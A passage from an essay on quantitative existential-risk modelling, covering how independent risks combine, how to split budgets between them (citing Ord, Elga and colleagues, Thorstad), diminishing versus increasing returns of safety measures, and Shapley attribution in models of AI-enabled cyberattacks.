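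All these values change as the government adopts other interventions. Halving misalignment halves the Birnbaum importance of failed oversight, to 0.10, and slightly raises that of misuse attempts, to 0.38. The standard importance measures also change only one event at a time, so they can miss failures that need to be fixed together. In the technique-and-law example, the lack of a working technique has a Birnbaum importance of only 0.04 when developers have a 20% chance of using one. This importance is 0.17 once the law raises that chance to 90%.

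The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to war in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risks. A war between great powers might not destroy humanity directly, so a list of only direct causes of extinction would leave it out. But it could make several other catastrophes more likely, so it would appear in many cut sets. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes by readers of the book, quotes Ord's estimate that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if we knew the great powers would stay at peace. Since Ord puts the total risk at about one in six, that is about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual risks in the book.

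### What the other dangers leave to save

A measure against one danger is worth less if another danger is likely to destroy humanity anyway. If two independent risks are 10% and 90%, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%, while removing the larger lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger risk is nine times as probable, but removing it lowers the total 81 times as much.

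If two independent risks have probabilities a and b, removing the first lowers the total risk by a(1 − b), and removing the second lowers it by b(1 − a). The ratio of these reductions equals the ratio of the two risks' odds. Here the odds are 9 and 1/9, so the reductions differ by a factor of 81. When both risks are small, the ratio of their odds is close to the ratio of their probabilities.

The result depends on the risks being independent. If the 10% risk threatens only futures that the 90% risk would also destroy, removing the smaller risk saves nothing and removing the larger saves 80 points. If the two never threaten the same future, removing the smaller saves 10 points and removing the larger saves 90. According to the same readers' notes, Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation, in which case removing the smaller risk here would save less than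 one point.

Ord also proposes that if we don't know which risks are easier to reduce, the world should fund work on each in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that the book doesn't justify this principle and that the principle's apparent source states it only as a conjecture. The split also depends on how we measure "contribution". For the 90% and 10% risks, the larger risk would get 99% of the money if we used the savings of 81 points and one point, 94% if we used the Shapley values of 85.5 and 5.5, and 90% if we used the raw probabilities.

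In a footnote, Ord suggests that a given amount of effort might change the odds of any risk by about the same factor. The critique points out that the same effort would then reduce risks near 50% by the most percentage points. Under that assumption, a small amount of effort would cut either the 90% risk or the 10% risk by the same number of points. But working on the 90% risk would do nine times as much good overall, because humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the 10% risk and only a 10% chance of surviving the 90% risk.

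### Raising the lowest chance of survival

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget between several independent risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which makes its overall chance 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, even though it adds only five percentage points instead of 40, because it raises the overall chance to 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

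Their solution ranks risks by "complacency", c, which is the current chance of survival divided by the amount that a unit of money would add to it. If the budget is T and k risks receive any money, each of those risks should get

T/k + (average complacency of the k risks − its own complacency).

The money goes first to the risk with the lowest complacency. Spending on a risk raises its complacency, and once it equals that of the next risk, the two share any further money equally. Suppose the whole budget could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 20% to 40%, or another from 60% to 90%. Dividing each current survival chance by the possible gain gives complacencies of 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 0.6/0.3 = 2, so all the money should go to the first risk. The overall survival chance is then 24%, compared with 18% if all the money goes to the second risk and 22.5% if it is split evenly.

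In experiments with 2,072 participants in total, Elga and colleagues then asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They responded fairly well to how much a project could achieve, but didn't give enough to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the risks in terms of survival didn't remove the error.

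The mistake has little effect when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared a risk with a 90% chance of survival to one with a 99% chance. A small increase in the first chance does only 10% more good than an equal increase in the second. If the lower chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%.

### What optimists and pessimists should fund

Two hypothetical funders agree that engineered pandemics pose a 10% risk of extinction, independent of the risk from AI. One puts the AI risk at 5% and the other at 90%. Each funder can halve one of the two risks.

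| Funder's estimate of AI risk | Saved by halving AI risk | Saved by halving pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.25 points | 4.75 points |
| 90% | 40.5 points | 0.5 points |

The optimist should fund pandemic work and the pessimist should fund AI safety. They agree on the pandemic risk and on how well both projects work, but the pandemic project is worth more than nine times as much to the optimist as to the pessimist.

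This assumes the pessimist can halve the AI risk as easily as the optimist can. If the same work halves the odds instead, the pessimist's 90% falls only to 81.8%, which saves 7.4 percentage points overall. AI safety is still the better choice, but its advantage is much smaller.

Some philosophers, including David Thorstad in *High risk, low reward*, argue that pessimism about existential risk lowers the value of reducing it. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) lists ignoring background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of that value. In a simple model where every century has the same risk r, people who survive this century can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by r/2, which is worth r/2 × 1/r, or half a century, whatever r is. Cutting the risk by one percentage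 point is worth a full century if r is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20%.

A lower starting risk raises the value of an intervention even more when the reduction is permanent. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a blog post, considers halving a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as humanity lasts. Halving a 50% yearly risk adds two expected years, while halving a 1% risk adds 100. The post's author was unsure about the model.

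Both calculations assume that the danger continues forever. A forecaster who expects AI to be dangerous for a few decades and then much safer can reject that assumption. Surviving the dangerous period would then be worth the same whether its risk was 10% or 90%. A measure that halves the risk would remove 45 percentage points for a forecaster who starts at 90% and 5 for one who starts at 10%, so it would be worth nine times as much to the more pessimistic forecaster.

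### Diminishing and increasing returns

The combination rule also determines whether each new measure in a portfolio is worth less or more than the last. Consider a pessimist who starts at 95% and has five equally strong measures, any of which alone would lower the risk to 86.4%. The table shows how many percentage points each one removes as the pessimist adds it:

| | Multiplying risk ratios | Multiplying hazard ratios | Multiplying odds ratios |
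|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Second | 7.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Third | 7.1 | 14.8 | 26.6 |
| Fourth | 6.5 | 14.2 | 22.3 |
| Fifth | 5.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Risk that remains | 59.0% | 32.3% | 7.3% |

With constant risk ratios, returns always diminish, because each measure removes the same share of a smaller risk. With constant odds ratios, returns grow until the risk falls to 50%, where the S-shaped curve is steepest, and then shrink. With constant hazard ratios, returns grow until the risk falls to 63% (a cumulative hazard of 1) and then shrink. If each measure removes a separate, independent danger, returns keep increasing, because each removal raises the chance of surviving to benefit from the next one.

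A pessimist who multiplies risk ratios can judge the measures one at a time and start with the best value for money, but one who multiplies odds ratios should judge the whole package. With odds ratios, the first measure is the worst value for money in the table, so a small funder might sensibly refuse to pay for it unless others commit to paying for the next two. An optimist who starts below 50% gets diminishing returns under all three rules, so it makes sense for them to buy the cheapest reductions first and stop when the next one costs too much.

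Supporters of a project that has achieved nothing can also use increasing returns as an excuse, because they can always claim that the benefits will come when other measures are in place. They should be able to name those measures and explain why the project needs them, as with the technique and the law.

This pattern may not hold when an estimate averages over different possible worlds. In the earlier example, the easy and hard worlds were equally likely and the average risk was 50%. The first measure removed 10.7 percentage points of risk and the second removed 13.7, whereas applying the odds rule to the average would have predicted diminishing returns. Most of the remaining risk was in the hard world, where the risk was still 75% after the first measure and the second measure removed more risk than the first.

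### Attribution in the cyber models

SaferAI's models of cyberattacks calculate total harm by multiplying four factors, such as the number of attackers. To measure how much each factor contributed to the extra harm from AI, Murray and colleagues applied Shapley values to the logarithm of total harm. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a factor's contribution doesn't depend on the order in which the factors are changed. Its Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one.

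If AI made attackers ten times as numerous and raised their chance of success by 50%, total harm would be 15 times as high. On the logarithmic scale, the number of attackers would account for 85% of the increase. Applying Shapley values to the harm in dollars would attribute 80% to it. The logarithmic version is easier to compute and avoids arguments about the order in which the factors change, but Murray and colleagues still had to choose a scale.

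No factor dominated across the study's nine scenarios. A factor that accounted for most of the change in one kind of attack could matter little in another, or even reduce the harm. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence, partly because the simulated experts expected more attempts to increase the chance of arrest. Some of the estimated reductions in harm probably come from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages even when the experts expected AI to make little difference. The "current" AI systems in the study date from October 2025.

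Murray and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such results to decide where to concentrate. But in a model that multiplies four factors, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, even one that AI didn't change and whose attributed share is therefore zero. Attribution would be a good guide if the increases caused by AI were the easiest to reverse, but the models don't show that. The shares also don't show how much AI changes the total harm, because Murray and colleagues scale them to add up to 100%, ignoring minus signs, whether AI raises the harm by 5% or multiplies it by 20.

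All four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in the estimates, so better data on only one of them would leave the total uncertain.

### Models that agree on the order

The risk-modelling workshop noted that models with different estimates of the total risk may still identify the same intervention as the most helpful. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model's Shapley values keep the same order when different experts supply the inputs. A stable order shows that the model is consistent, but its results could still be wrong.

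If models agree on how interventions rank individually, that ranking is enough to choose one intervention when all cost the same, but not to choose a pair. Suppose that in two models, A alone would cut an 80% risk by 40 percentage points, B by 32 and C by 20. If B blocks only scenarios that A already blocks, and C blocks only scenarios that A misses, then A and B together leave a 40% risk, while A and C leave 20%. A and C are therefore the best pair, even though C ranks last individually in both models.

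Elga therefore recommends showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of separate projects. Modellers could likewise compare how they rank combinations of measures. Three measures make three pairs. If two models ranked those pairs in the same order, a government with money for two measures would know which pair to fund, even if the baseline risk was 20% in one model and 80% in the other.
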